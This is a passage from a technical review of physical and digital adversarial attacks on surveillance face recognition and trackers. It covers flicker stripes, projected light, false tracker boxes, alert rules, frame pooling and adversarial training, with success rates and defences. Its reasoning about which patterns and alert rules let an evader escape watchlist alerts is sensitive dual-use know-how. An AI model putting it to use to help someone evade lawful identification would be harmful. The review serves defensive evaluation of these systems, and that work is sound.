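$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}(i,j)=x(i,j)\cdot k\int_{t_i}^{t_i+t_e} l(t)\,dt$$

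Here $x(i,j)$ is the face image without the flicker, $l(t)$ is the brightness of the lamp at time $t$, and $k$ is a constant for the sensor. The exposure of row $i$ starts at $t_i$ and lasts for $t_e$. Because each row starts at a slightly different time, each can collect a different amount of light.

The effect depends heavily on the exposure time. For example, if a lamp is on for one unit of time and off for the next, a row exposed for one unit can receive full light or none at all, depending on when its exposure starts. A row exposed for nine units always receives between four and five units of light, so the stripes become faint. With an exposure of exactly two units, every row receives the same amount of light and the stripes disappear.

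Fang and colleagues photographed three volunteers with one model of phone, using a very short exposure, which favours strong stripes. They argue that an attacker could adjust the flicker to suit another camera, but they did not test this. The table gives their results at three distances. In the detection columns, success means that the software failed to find the face in an image. In the matching columns, it means that the software wrongly matched pictures of two different people.

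| Distance | Detection: Dlib | Detection: MTCNN, RetinaFace | Matching: Dlib | Matching: FaceNet, ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 cm | 97.67% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 23 cm | 95.67% | 100% | 90.66% | 100% |
| 28 cm | 92.67% | 100% | 90.32% | 100% |

The success rates are high, but 28 cm is closer than most people would come to a street camera. A distant face fills fewer rows of the image, so a stripe that crosses part of a nearby face could darken the whole of a distant one or miss it. The volunteers' results can't show which would happen more often. The number of images is also unclear. The paper describes ten pictures of each volunteer at each distance, but no whole number of images out of 30 gives 95.67%.

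Fang and colleagues tested the matching attack, which they call "dodging", with the stripes on both faces being compared. Their threat model assumes that the attacker controls the lamp when the system enrols people. This might be possible at an office door but would rarely apply to a police watchlist, where the enrolled picture usually comes from somewhere else. "Dodging" usually means evasion, but the paper gives no results for comparing a striped face with an ordinary portrait of the same person, which is the comparison that matters for evasion.

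The researchers tested two ways of repairing the images. With narrow stripes, a filter that removes fine repeating patterns let Dlib find the face again in all the repaired images and MTCNN in at least 93.3%, but RetinaFace in only 26.7 to 66.7%. With the widest stripes, the filter restored no detections. Software that fills in missing parts of an image had only a limited effect, for which the paper gives no rates.

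*They See Me Rollin'* (2021) describes a related attack that disturbs the image with a bright, rapidly changing light, such as a cheap laser. The paper demonstrates the attack on seven cameras, including semi-professional surveillance models, so the weakness is not limited to phones. In tests of object detection, not face detection, the attack hid up to 75% of the objects that the software would otherwise have found. The paper also adds a component to an object detector to recognise the attack, and describes this component as accurate and lightweight.

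A global shutter, which exposes all rows at once, should prevent the stripes. Fast flicker could still make some whole frames darker than others, though a longer exposure would reduce this. Fang and colleagues did not compare shutters, so the expected benefit is inferred only from how the sensors work.

### Patterns from a projector

A projector can put a more detailed pattern on a face than a few lamps can. In *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020) tested projected patterns on 50 people, using a webcam in a room with fixed lighting. Worn patterns optimised over many simulated conditions are slow to compute because the software evaluates each condition separately. To make the projector attack fast enough for live use, the researchers averaged several shifted, rotated and resized pictures of the attacker into one, then optimised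 the light pattern on that average and the original picture together.

All ten people who tried to evade recognition succeeded against FaceNet and SphereFace, whose internals the researchers knew, and seven succeeded against a commercial system the researchers could not inspect. Each attempt lasted about 30 seconds, and one matching image in that time counted as a successful impersonation. The paper does not state how many images had to fall below the threshold for an evasion to count, so the evasion results are hard to apply to surveillance, where one recognised frame can be enough for an alert.

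Impersonation succeeded less often. Of 25 people who tried to pass as the actor Rowan Atkinson, 23 succeeded on FaceNet, 21 on SphereFace and 15 on the commercial system. Some attempts failed because the light covered so much of the face that the software could no longer detect it, though this would have helped someone trying to evade a watchlist. Others failed because strong light in the room overpowered the projector, which suggests that daylight would be a serious obstacle.

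Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System*, adapted the method to a small projector and aimed only at impersonation. Cheap projectors blur detail and distort colour, so they simulated these losses while designing the pattern. They tested it in an office on five people and five artificial heads or masks. When they knew the target model, the average ArcFace similarity for real people fell from 0.77 in the edited pictures to 0.67 in the photographs, and the FaceNet average fell from 0.88 to 0.68. The scores for the photographs were still well above the thresholds of 0.28 for ArcFace and 0.43 for FaceNet.

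Nearly all the attacks succeeded, but Jiang and colleagues took three photographs of each attacker and counted only the best. They used the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on a standard set of face pairs, and an operator searching a large watchlist would probably set stricter ones. Three commercial services gave the same projected faces mean confidence scores of 70.2%, 80.7% and 45.8%. Without those services' thresholds, the scores do not show how many faces would have matched.

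Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProjAttacker*, also aim at impersonation, using a method that models how skin reflects the projected light and how the camera processes the image. They argue that presentation attack detection often catches masks because they cover the face, which projected light does not do. *Supplementary Material for ProjAttacker* (2025) reports negligible problems aligning the pattern in 50 physical tests, and recommends the method for access control, phone unlocking and attendance systems. In all three settings, the attacker can stand still in front of the camera, so keeping the projection in place is much easier than it would be on a moving face in a street.

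The wider literature has the same bias. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reviews 40 papers on attacks that people carry out in front of a camera. Its examples of complete systems tested outside the laboratory are phones and commercial apps.

### How a few wrong boxes mislead a tracker

A tracker must tolerate a detector that sometimes misses an object or reports one that does not exist. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) explains how a common design does this. The detector draws a box around each object. The tracker uses the object's position and speed to predict where it will be in the next frame, then looks for a box that overlaps the prediction. With the recommended settings for 30 frames per second, the tracker starts a new track after 6 frames of detections and deletes an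 old one after 60 frames without a match.

An attacker who only suppresses detection would therefore have to succeed in 60 frames in a row to delete the track. This helps a self-driving car keep tracking an obstacle, but it is less useful for face recognition, because the recognition model has nothing to compare in frames without a detected face, even if the tracker can still predict where the person is.

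Jia and colleagues found that an attacker can do much more with a few false boxes. Suppose a simplified tracker treats every detection as exact and is following a box 40 pixels wide, which is at position 100 and moving right by 2 pixels a frame. The tracker predicts position 102 for the next frame, but the attack removes the real box and puts a false one at 92. This is close enough to 102 for the tracker to accept the false box, so it calculates that the object is now moving left by 8 pixels a frame. It then predicts position 84, and a second false box at 74 increases the calculated speed to 18 pixels a frame.

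When the attack stops, the tracker searches for the object at position 56, but the object has reached 106. The boxes no longer overlap, so the tracker treats the object as new. The old track can continue without an object for up to two seconds, and the object has no track until the detector has found it in enough frames.

The researchers tested this on 20 driving clips, chosen by hand from a random sample of 100. The attack needed two to three consecutive frames on average. With three frames it succeeded nearly every time, compared with at most about 25% for an attack that only removed the real box. The researchers knew the detector they were attacking. They altered recorded frames digitally, and the targets were parked cars and cars on the road, so the results do not show that the attack works with a physical object in front of a camera, or on pedestrians or faces.

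Losing a track would also have different consequences in surveillance. A car that disappears from a driving system for a fifth of a second could cause a crash, whereas a person who loses their track in surveillance video gets a new one a few frames later, and with it another chance of being recognised. The attack would help an evader mainly if it kept breaking the track into pieces too short to trigger an alert. A drifting track might also attach to somebody walking nearby, but Jia and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it separated an object from its track, and did not test whether two objects could swap tracks.

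### Second cameras and alarms for missing faces

A second camera could help against attacks that depend on one camera's settings. If it used a different exposure time, stripes that hid a face from the first camera might be faint in its picture. Pairing a camera that has an infrared filter with one that doesn't could similarly help against attacks that use infrared light. Projected visible light would be harder to counter because it would appear in both pictures, although a pattern designed for one viewing angle might work less well from another. The studies of light attacks on faces described here did not test a second surveillance camera as a defence.

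An operator could also set an alarm for anyone whose body the software detects but whose face it never finds. This would reveal missed face detections, which the normal system does not, but it would also go off for people who look down, turn away or wear a hood. If 2% of 10,000 daily passers-by never showed a detectable face, the camera would raise 200 alarms a day, twenty times the College of Policing's usual limit for false alerts. The 2% is illustrative, and an operator could measure the real figure on ordinary footage before introducing the alarm.

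The alarm for a missing face would also depend on the person detector, which people can attack too. Nguyen, Arora and colleagues cite work in which Simen Thys and colleagues printed patches to evade such detectors. Someone who hid both their face and their body from the software would trigger neither that alarm nor a watchlist alert.

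## From single frames to an alert: how much of a video an attack must defeat

A person walking past a surveillance camera usually leaves dozens of face images in one track, and the software must decide from them whether to raise an alert. The same share of recognised frames may or may not trigger an alert, depending on the system's rule and how those frames are spread over the track.

### Three alert rules

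Let $f_t$ be the embedding of frame $t$, scaled to length 1, and let $w$ be the embedding of a person on the watchlist. The similarity score for the frame is $s_t=\cos(f_t,w)$, and $\tau$ is the threshold. In a track of $T$ frames, the simplest rule raises an alert if the best frame reaches the threshold:

$$\max_{1\le t\le T} s_t\ge\tau$$

An evader has to keep every frame below the threshold, including any in which they glance at the camera in good light.

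A persistence rule asks for at least $k$ recognised frames in some window of $n$ consecutive frames:

$$\max_{j}\ \sum_{t=j}^{j+n-1}\mathbf{1}[s_t\ge\tau]\ \ge\ k$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[s_t\ge\tau]$ is 1 if frame $t$ reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the recognised frames in the window that starts at frame $j$. In their trial of printed masks, Zolfi and colleagues required seven recognised frames in a window of ten, so an evader could be recognised in up to six frames of every window without triggering an alert.

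Pooling combines the embeddings first and makes one comparison at the end:

$$r=\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t f_t,\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t=1,\qquad \cos(r,w)\ge\tau$$

With equal weights $a_t$, the pooled embedding $r$ is an ordinary average, which can match the watchlist even when no single frame does. In a made-up example, the watchlist embedding is (2, 1, 2), the threshold is 0.80, and two frames have the embeddings (3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3). Each frame scores 0.67, so neither of the other rules would raise an alert. Their average, (1.5, 0, 1.5), scores 0.94.

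The average does better because the two frames' errors point in different directions and partly cancel. If a pattern pushes every frame the same way, the errors don't cancel. For example, if both frames gave (3, 0, 0), the average would also score 0.67. Pooling should therefore help more against blur and changing poses than against a mask worn throughout the walk.

### How a network weighs the frames

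An equal average gives a blurred frame as much influence as a sharp one. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Aggregation Network for Video Face Recognition*, trained a small network to choose the weights instead. It computes a score $e_t$ for each frame and converts the scores into weights:

$$e_t=q\cdot f_t,\qquad a_t=\frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}$$

Here $q$ is a list of numbers that the network learns in training. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. The network then repeats the step with a new list, $q^1=\tanh(Wr^0+b)$, where $r^0$ is the result of the first round and $W$ and $b$ are also learned. The new list lets the second set of weights depend on whose face is in the track.

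Yang and colleagues trained the network only to recognise people, without labels for image quality, and it learned to give little weight to faces that were blurred, partly covered, badly exposed or turned far to one side.

Later designs refine the weighting. *Video Face Recognition* (2019) gives each number in the embedding its own weight, and reports better results than equal averaging on IJB-S, a collection that includes surveillance video. In *Recurrent Embedding Aggregation Network for Video Face Recognition* (2019), each frame's weight also depends on the other frames. The reasoning is that most face images in surveillance footage are poor and only a few are fairly good.

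Weighting frames unequally can allow the system to recognise a person even when the attack fails only briefly. Suppose nine frames out of ten give the embedding (2, −2, 1), which scores 0.44 against the same watchlist entry, and one clear frame gives (2, 2, 1), which scores 0.89. With equal weights, the averaged embedding scores 0.53, below the threshold of 0.80. If the network gives the clear frame 40% of the weight, the score rises to 0.82 and the system raises an alert.

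However, the weights always add up to 1, so if the attack affects all ten frames, the network can only shift weight among attacked faces. Because Yang and colleagues compute the weights from the embeddings, anything that changes a frame's embedding can also change its weight.

### From a frame rate to an alert

The simplest way to estimate alerts from a frame recognition rate is to assume that every frame has the same chance $p$ of recognition and that the frames are independent. The chance of at least one recognised frame among $T$, and the chance of at least $k$ in a window of $n$, are then

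$$1-(1-p)^T\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

The table applies these formulas to rates from the trials on volunteers. The percentages in its last three columns are arithmetic, not measurements.

| Condition | Frames recognised | At least 1 frame in 80 | 3 in 10, per window | 7 in 10, per window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed make-up | 1.22% | 62.5% | 0.02% | Practically 0 |
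| Adversarial fabric mask | 5.72% | 99.1% | 1.7% | 0.00002% |
| Forehead patch, outdoors, ArcFace | At most 34.5% | Practically 100% | 73% | 2.4% |
| No make-up | 47.57% | Practically 100% | 93% | 13% |

On these assumptions, the make-up that cut recognition to about one frame in eighty would still fail more often than not against a best-frame rule. It would be very effective against a rule that requires matches in 3 of 10 consecutive frames, because the chance that any of the 71 overlapping windows in an 80-frame track would meet that rule is below 0.5%.

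The figure for the forehead patch comes from Kaznacheev and colleagues' outdoor result, in which ArcFace misidentified the wearer in 65.5% of frames, leaving at most 34.5% correct. Although such a patch would defeat recognition in most frames, its wearer would still trigger an alert in almost every 80-frame track under a rule of 3 in 10.

### Why the frames are not independent

The trials contradict the assumption that frames are independent. If each frame had an independent 5.72% chance of being recognised, about one window in five million would meet the 7-in-10 rule. But the system of Zolfi and colleagues identified one of the 30 people who wore the fabric mask, so the recognised frames must have been concentrated in that person's walk.

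This is to be expected, because neighbouring video frames are a fraction of a second apart and show nearly the same pose, distance and light. If a pattern fails in one frame because the wearer has turned towards a lamp, it will probably fail in the next few. A digital attacker can exploit the same similarity. The method in *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight* (2024) hides faces from detection software by computing a change for one frame and carrying it over to the neighbouring frames, based on an estimate of how the picture has moved.

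Guetta and colleagues published recognition rates for each person and camera in their make-up trial, which allows a more detailed check. The system recognised eight of the twenty participants (40%) at least once in the designed make-up, and their recognition rates are consistent with walks of 73 to 115 frames. If every participant's frames each had an independent 1.22% chance of recognition, the system would recognise 59 to 76% of people at least once in walks of that length, more than the 40% observed.

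The recognised frames were also unevenly divided between the two cameras. For seven of the eight people, each person's recognised frames all came from a single camera. The person with the highest recognition rate had six recognised frames, all apparently from the second camera. If those six had been spread at random through the walk, the chance of this would have been about 4%.

Clustering changes the estimate for a persistence rule much more. Four of the twenty participants appear to have had between three and six recognised frames. The cameras recorded ten frames a second, so a 3-in-10 rule would have raised an alert for any of the four who had three recognised frames within one second. The paper doesn't give the order of the frames, so anywhere from none to four of the participants (0% to 20%) could have triggered an alert, compared with less than 0.5% in the calculation.

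A trial that reports only an average also cannot show how many people would escape, because people differ in how often the system recognises them even before any attack. Without make-up, the system recognised one woman in 20.69% of frames and another in 73.68%. The same drop in similarity could let the first woman evade a persistence rule while the second still easily triggered it.

The most similar person in the database does not trigger an alert if their score falls below the system's threshold. Kaznacheev and colleagues appear to count a frame as misidentified when somebody else is the closest match, and they do not say whether they also applied a threshold. If the right person comes first with a score of 0.70 and the threshold is 0.80, the frame would count as correct but contribute nothing to an alert.

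The opposite can happen too. The researchers compared each wearer with large collections of celebrity and news photographs, where a stranger might score slightly higher than the wearer's own picture. On a shorter watchlist without that stranger, the wearer's picture could rank first and pass the threshold. The 73% in the table is therefore only a rough guide, even if the independence assumption holds.

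### The cost of an easier rule

Operators could make evasion harder by raising an alert on a single matching frame, but this would also give every innocent passer-by more chances to match somebody. Zolfi and colleagues chose a threshold at which 1% of comparisons between different people produced a false match, then added the 7-in-10 rule to reduce false alarms. With that threshold, 80 independent frames and one person on the watchlist, a single-frame rule would raise a false alert for 55% of passers-by, compared with at most 0.26% for a 3-in-10 rule.

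For a crowd of 10,000, that is about 5,500 false alerts compared with no more than 26. Even 26 exceeds the College of Policing's usual limit of ten, and a real watchlist has many more entries. With 100 people enrolled, a best-frame rule could stay within the limit only if no more than about one comparison in eight million produced a false match. This would require a much higher threshold, which would make evasion easier.

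Here, too, real frames are not independent, because a passer-by who looks like someone on the watchlist tends to look like them in frame after frame. A persistence rule filters out brief false matches, such as a blurred frame that happens to resemble an enrolled person, but it offers little protection to someone like Shaun Thompson, whom the police system matched with his brother.

Yang and colleagues tested different rules when false matches have to be rare. They used IJB-A, a collection of photographs and videos of 500 people in varied poses and lighting, and compared sets of images instead of tracks from a single camera. The best-pair method scores two sets by their most similar pair of images, one from each set. The table's first two result columns give the share of enrolled people each method found when 1% or 10% of searches for people outside the database produced a false match. The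 last column shows how often the right person ranked first, regardless of the threshold.

| Method | Found at 1% false matches | Found at 10% false matches | Right person ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best pair | 2.6% | 29.3% | 85.3% |
| Equal average | 63.4% | 87.9% | 93.1% |
| Learned weights | 80.4% | 90.9% | 95.4% |

Scoring by the most similar pair of images ranked people quite well but was almost useless at a strict threshold. With so many pairs to choose from, two strangers often have one pair that looks alike, and the threshold has to be set above the scores of these accidental matches. The method could therefore help an investigator who reads a list of candidates, but not a live system with a limited number of officers to respond to alerts.

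The drop would probably be smaller in street surveillance. The sets contained up to 190 images each, so the best pair was chosen from far more comparisons than a track and one or two enrolled portraits would provide. The recognition network also dates from 2016. In the same paper, on YouTube videos with less variation in pose and lighting, matching by the best pair was correct in 94.96% of comparisons and matching with the learned weights in 95.72%.

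When Yang and colleagues averaged the frames within each IJB-A video first, then averaged across videos and photographs, the result for equal averaging rose from 63.4% to 79.3% at the strict setting. A long video no longer outweighed everything else just because it contained many similar frames. The result for learned weights rose much less, from 80.4% to 81.7%, which suggests that they had already reduced the influence of long, poor videos. A surveillance system could apply the same idea to a track by averaging over short stretches before combining them.

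### Attacks on pooled embeddings and quality weights

Six searches of the preprint server arXiv in 2026 found no attack aimed specifically at a pooled face embedding or at the weights used to form it. The search topics were pooled video embeddings, image sets, face-quality scores, consistency between frames, and cloaks for video. The searches covered only arXiv, so such work may exist elsewhere.

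The most relevant results on faces concern still images. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) measures how close the embeddings of altered photographs come to the centre of the target identity. Attacks that aimed at the embedding came closer to this centre than attacks that only changed a classifier's answer. An impersonator who must pass a pooled comparison would presumably need to attack the embedding, since frames that only just cross a classifier's boundary would move the average less far towards the target.

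The closest evidence on attacks against quality weights comes by analogy from software that rates ordinary photographs. In examples from *Black-box Adversarial Attacks Against Image Quality Assessment Models* (2024), small changes to the pixels lowered one picture's predicted quality from 8.52 to 0.25 and raised another's from 3.44 to 9.72. If face-quality networks have the same weakness, an attacker who can alter the video stream could remove the clear frames' influence while leaving them looking almost unchanged. In the earlier example, the alert required the clear frame to have at least about 38% of the weight.

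A passer-by cannot change pixels but can turn away or cover part of the face, which lowers the quality of individual frames. A pattern that stays sharp in the picture might keep a high weight, though. It is an open question whether the network of Yang and colleagues would give frames with a printed mask a high weight, or a low one because the face is covered. The answer would matter only if other frames showed the face without the mask.

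Studies of action recognition and other video classification offer further analogies, though none involves matching faces. *From Pretrain to Pain* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that pushes a video's embeddings away from their original values, using only an openly available model on which other developers have built their systems. The attack in *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack* (2019) adds specially made frames to a clip to change the decision about the whole clip. Both attacks require access to the video file, but they suggest that combining many frames into one decision does not by itself protect a system.

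A pattern that repeats in every frame seems especially hard to average away. *FeatureFool* (2025) tests this with a defence that shuffles a video's frames to disrupt the attack. More than 60 of 100 attacked videos still fooled the classifier, which *FeatureFool* attributes to every frame carrying the same pattern regardless of its position. Pooling like that of Yang and colleagues ignores frame order, so it could not be used to detect such a pattern from the sequence. A printed mask is the obvious physical counterpart to this kind of pattern.

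### Using disagreement between frames as a defence

If an attack works in some frames and fails in others, the embeddings in a track should disagree more than usual. A system could measure this by comparing neighbours:

$$D=1-\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\cos(f_t,f_{t+1})$$

$D$ is 0 if all the embeddings point in the same direction and grows as those of neighbouring frames diverge. A high value could prompt an officer to look at the track. It might also reveal that the software has mistakenly joined two people's tracks.

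The same arXiv searches found no published defence of this kind for face recognition. *V-MAD* (2024) uses many frames of a face to detect morphed portraits, which blend two people's faces into one picture. It uses image quality to combine the results from several frames or to select the best frame, but it does not treat disagreement between frames as a sign of attack.

In video classification, researchers have tried the idea more directly. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) describes AdvIT, a method by Xiao and colleagues that detects attacked frames by their inconsistency with neighbouring frames but does not repair them. The paper also describes a method that rebuilds attacked frames from clean neighbouring ones, but its developers tested it only against black-box attacks. This method would also have no clean frames to work from if a person wore a mask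 all the way down a corridor.

*PAT* (2021) detects attacks with something close to a persistence rule. Its network examines frames individually, and the system treats a video as attacked if the network flags at least three of them, so one or two mistaken flags are not enough to misclassify a clean video. The method reached an AUC of 94.2%, meaning that a randomly chosen attacked video was scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one about 94% of the time. An AUC does not give the false-alarm rate at a particular setting, which an operator with thousands of innocent passers-by would need to know.

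The corridor trial suggests that disagreement between frames could be a misleading sign of an attack on face recognition. Participants without make-up matched in roughly half their frames, while most of those in the designed make-up never matched. A check for tracks that mix matches and non-matches would have flagged many of the walks without make-up and missed the most successful evaders.

Comparing the embeddings directly, as $D$ does, might separate the two groups better, because frames can all fall below the threshold and still differ from each other. Guetta and colleagues published recognition rates but not similarities between neighbouring frames, so their results can't show whether it does. A digital attacker could also aim for smoothness, which would make a check on neighbouring frames less useful. *ReToMe-VA* (2024), another attack on video classifiers, assesses its altered clips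 for flicker, smooth motion and a consistent appearance of the subject.

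## Training recognition models on attacked faces

In adversarial training, developers attack their own recognition model while training it, so that it learns to recognise attacked faces. The method works best against changes similar to those used in training. In published tests, a model that resisted patterned glasses could still fail against a patterned face mask. Models trained this way also recognised unaltered faces less accurately in these tests.

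### One round of training

Each round of training uses three photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else. Software alters the first photograph, within a set limit, to make its embedding less similar to that of the person's second photograph and more similar to the stranger's. It then adjusts the model so that the embeddings of the person's two photographs are close again. The next round attacks the adjusted model, because changes that worked against the old version may no longer work.

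For embeddings, one way to write the objective is

$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,p,n}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ \max\big(0,\ m-\cos(f(x+\delta),f(p))+\cos(f(x+\delta),f(n))\big)\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the photograph under attack, $p$ is another photograph of the same person, and $n$ is a photograph of someone else. $S$ is the set of allowed changes $\delta$, and $m$ is the margin by which the attacked face should be more similar to $p$ than to $n$. The search over $\delta$ finds the most damaging change, and the minimisation over $f$ trains the model to withstand it.

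If the margin is 0.3, and the attacked face scores 0.5 against the person's own picture and 0.4 against the stranger's, the loss is 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.2. If training raises the 0.5 to 0.8, the sum falls to −0.1 and the loss is set to 0. Without the stranger's photograph, the model could satisfy the objective by giving everybody the same embedding.

*Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization* (2019) applies adversarial training with image triplets to face recognition. There is also evidence from other kinds of image that such training can make embeddings more stable. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (2021), the embeddings of adversarially trained models moved much less under attack. On a set of web pages used to study phishing, the closest match was correct 56.7% of the time under attack, compared with 42.8% for an earlier system.

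### Recognising people the model never trained on

A closed-set system recognises a fixed group of people who all appear in its training data, whereas an open-set system usually has to recognise people who don't appear there. A police watchlist is open-set because officers add people without retraining the model. *Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge* (2018), which tests recognition on low-resolution surveillance faces, treats open-set identification as the more realistic default.

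A closed-set system identifies a person correctly if their own record is the closest match. Suppose an attack lowers a woman's similarity to her own record from 0.90 to 0.50, while the next closest record scores 0.30. A closed-set system still identifies her, but a watchlist system with a threshold of 0.80 raises no alert. The watchlist system needs a threshold because the person on camera may not be on the list.

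Training can include attacked images of everyone a closed-set model will have to recognise. But a watchlist system has to apply what it learned from other people's faces to someone new. According to *Exploring Factors for Improving Low Resolution Face Recognition* (2019), a watchlist typically holds one sharp frontal image per person, which the system compares with low-resolution faces that vary in pose, lighting and blur.

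An attack can also damage a model's ability to tell known categories from unknown ones. *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (2022) reports that adding an adversarial rectangle to images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, cut an ordinary model's accuracy from 93.12% to 32.93%. The model's AUC for separating known from unknown categories fell from 81.20 to 54.08, where 50 is no better than guessing.

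### Training on rectangles

Ordinary adversarial training uses faint changes across the whole image, whereas glasses or a sticker change a small area greatly. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) tested whether ordinary adversarial training also protects against these localised changes. It used a closed-set model that recognised ten people, and digitally added adversarial eyeglass frames to the photographs.

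The training gave poor protection. Under strong attacks, even the most robust version recognised fewer than 40% of the faces. Its accuracy on unaltered faces was below 70%, about 20 percentage points lower than the original model's. The trained models resisted faint pixel changes much better, so Wu and colleagues concluded that the training had prepared them for the wrong kind of attack.

They proposed training on rectangles instead. Software places a rectangle on each training image, choosing its position and pattern to cause as much error as possible, and the model learns to recognise the image despite it. The rectangle stands in for glasses, stickers and other things that cover part of a face. A later evaluation, *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021), reports that the method gave an 80% improvement against eyeglass frames on a closed-set model. This presumably means percentage points,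 because an undefended model of this type had an accuracy of only 1% in the same evaluation, and training on rectangles raised it to more than 70%.

### FACESEC's test of five systems

Tong and colleagues tested whether this success extended to other models and patterns, using VGGFace, FaceNet and ArcFace models with 18, 50 and 101 layers. The closed-set version of each model recognised 100 people, and the test used one photograph of each person, so one percentage point represents one photograph. Software drew all the patterns on the photographs, and nobody wore them in front of a camera.

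The evaluation varied what the attacker knew about the training data and the network's design. The table gives the range of evasion success rates across the five closed-set systems before any defensive training.

| Pattern | Attacker knows neither | Training data only | Network design only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint changes to the whole image | 40–87% | 51–92% | 81–100% | 94–100% |
| Eyeglass frames | 3–23% | 3–28% | 26–90% | 98–100% |
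| Stickers | 0–5% | 1–6% | 8–92% | 94–100% |
| Face mask with coloured blocks | 26–30% | 32–42% | 54–83% | 99–100% |

For every wearable pattern, knowing the network design helped the attacker more than knowing the training data. Stickers evaded FaceNet in 1% of cases when the attacker knew only the training data, and in 92% when the attacker knew only the design. Someone walking past a police camera would usually know neither, and in that case the mask was the most successful wearable pattern. Some of its success may come from covering the lower face, because the evaluation counted every recognition error as a success for the attacker and did not test a plain mask for comparison.

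Tong and colleagues also attacked open-set versions of VGGFace and FaceNet without knowing their design or training data. Eyeglass frames succeeded in 79% of cases on VGGFace and 54% on FaceNet, compared with 23% and 13% on the closed-set versions. Masks succeeded in 67% and 62%, compared with 26% and 30%. The researchers concluded that open-set systems are more vulnerable, which fits how a threshold works. However, faint changes to the whole image were less successful on the open-set versions, at 26% and 55%, compared with 40% and 83%. The two tests also used different photographs and training data, which may explain part of the gap.

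Impersonation was much harder. An attacker who knew neither the design nor the training data succeeded with wearable patterns in at most 2% of closed-set cases.

Another experiment tested whether a single pattern could work for many people, as it would have to if someone sold printed masks. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, one mask pattern shared by 20 people caused errors for 56 to 91% of them, and shared eyeglass frames caused errors for 2 to 62%. The published mask results for the 18-layer and 101-layer ArcFace models are identical throughout this test, which may be a copying mistake.

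Tong and colleagues then retrained all five closed-set systems on faces attacked with rectangles. VGGFace then recognised more than 70% of people in adversarial eyeglass frames or stickers, but masks still fooled it easily. Mask attacks kept a success rate above 70% on four of the five systems. On FaceNet, their success rate fell from 100% to 24%, while frames and stickers remained considerably more effective. Protection therefore depended on the combination of model and pattern, and an operator could not predict protection against masks from a test with glasses.

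The researchers did not retrain the open-set systems, so the evaluation does not show whether training on rectangles would protect a watchlist.

### The cost in accuracy and training time

In *RobFR*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured the benefits and drawbacks of adversarial training for open-set face models. They trained the models to identify people in celebrity photographs altered by attacks, then tested them on pairs of other photographs. The attacks used in training were faint, changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255.

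The table compares ordinary and adversarially trained models that use the same loss function, the formula that training is meant to minimise. The last two columns give the median change an attacker needed for evasion, measured first by the largest change to any pixel and then by the root-mean-square change over the image. The comparison is approximate because the two groups of models may also differ in other ways.

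| Loss function | Accuracy on unaltered pairs | Largest pixel change needed | Root-mean-square change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | 99.6% → 88.9% | 1.50 → 9.88 | 0.77 → 1.72 |
| AM-Softmax | 99.2% → 85.0% | 1.41 → 9.88 | 0.77 → 2.31 |
| CosFace | 99.7% → 86.2% | 1.78 → 9.83 | 0.91 → 2.30 |
| ArcFace | 99.7% → 87.7% | 1.72 → 9.89 | 0.86 → 2.16 |

Training on attacked faces let the models withstand pixel changes about 5.5 to 7 times as large as they could without it, when the attack had the same kind of limit as in training. With the other kind of limit, they withstood changes only about two to three times as large. The training also lowered accuracy on unaltered faces by 11 to 14 percentage points.

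In practice, this loss of accuracy could produce many more false matches. The ordinary ArcFace model gave a wrong answer for 0.3% of pairs, and the one trained on attacked faces for 12.3%. If false matches and missed matches were equally common, comparing 10,000 passers-by who are not on the watchlist with a single enrolled face would produce about 30 false matches with the first model and 1,230 with the second. To reduce that number, an operator would have to raise the match threshold, and would then miss more people who are on the watchlist.

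Kilany and Mahfouz attribute the loss of clean accuracy to distortions in the embedding space. Shaun Thompson and his brother, whom the police system confused without any attack, can illustrate this. The details that distinguish two brothers may be small, and a model that has learned to ignore small changes may ignore some of those details too.

Kilany and Mahfouz mention TRADES, a training method that tries to balance accuracy on unaltered faces against robustness, as a way to limit the loss of accuracy. In *RobFR*, it made little difference. TRADES was slightly more robust than the standard method and reached 91.0% on unaltered faces, compared with 91.3%. The survey also reports that newer methods reduce the loss further, but gives no figures.

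Training time depends mainly on how many steps the software takes to find each attack, because each step requires about as much computation as an ordinary training update. *RobFR* used nine steps per image, which requires about ten times the computation of ordinary training. Wu and colleagues compared seven steps with 50, or about eight and 51 times the ordinary computation, and found a negligible difference in robustness to eyeglass-frame attacks, so a developer can avoid the 50-step version. The trained model processes a video frame as quickly as an ordinarily trained one, but the operator has to compute new embeddings for everyone on the watchlist.

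These accuracy figures come from photographs of celebrities, and the loss of accuracy from adversarial training could be larger or smaller on surveillance footage. Blur already removes fine detail, so training a model to ignore such detail might reduce accuracy less, or it might stop the model from using the little that remains. Non-exhaustive searches of arXiv in 2026 found no measurement of adversarial training on surveillance faces. Such a measurement could use the dataset from *Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge*, which has 220,890 training images of 5,319 people. The paper's default method first trains a model on CASIA-WebFace, the celebrity collection that *RobFR* used for adversarial training.

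### Random coverings and synthetic masks

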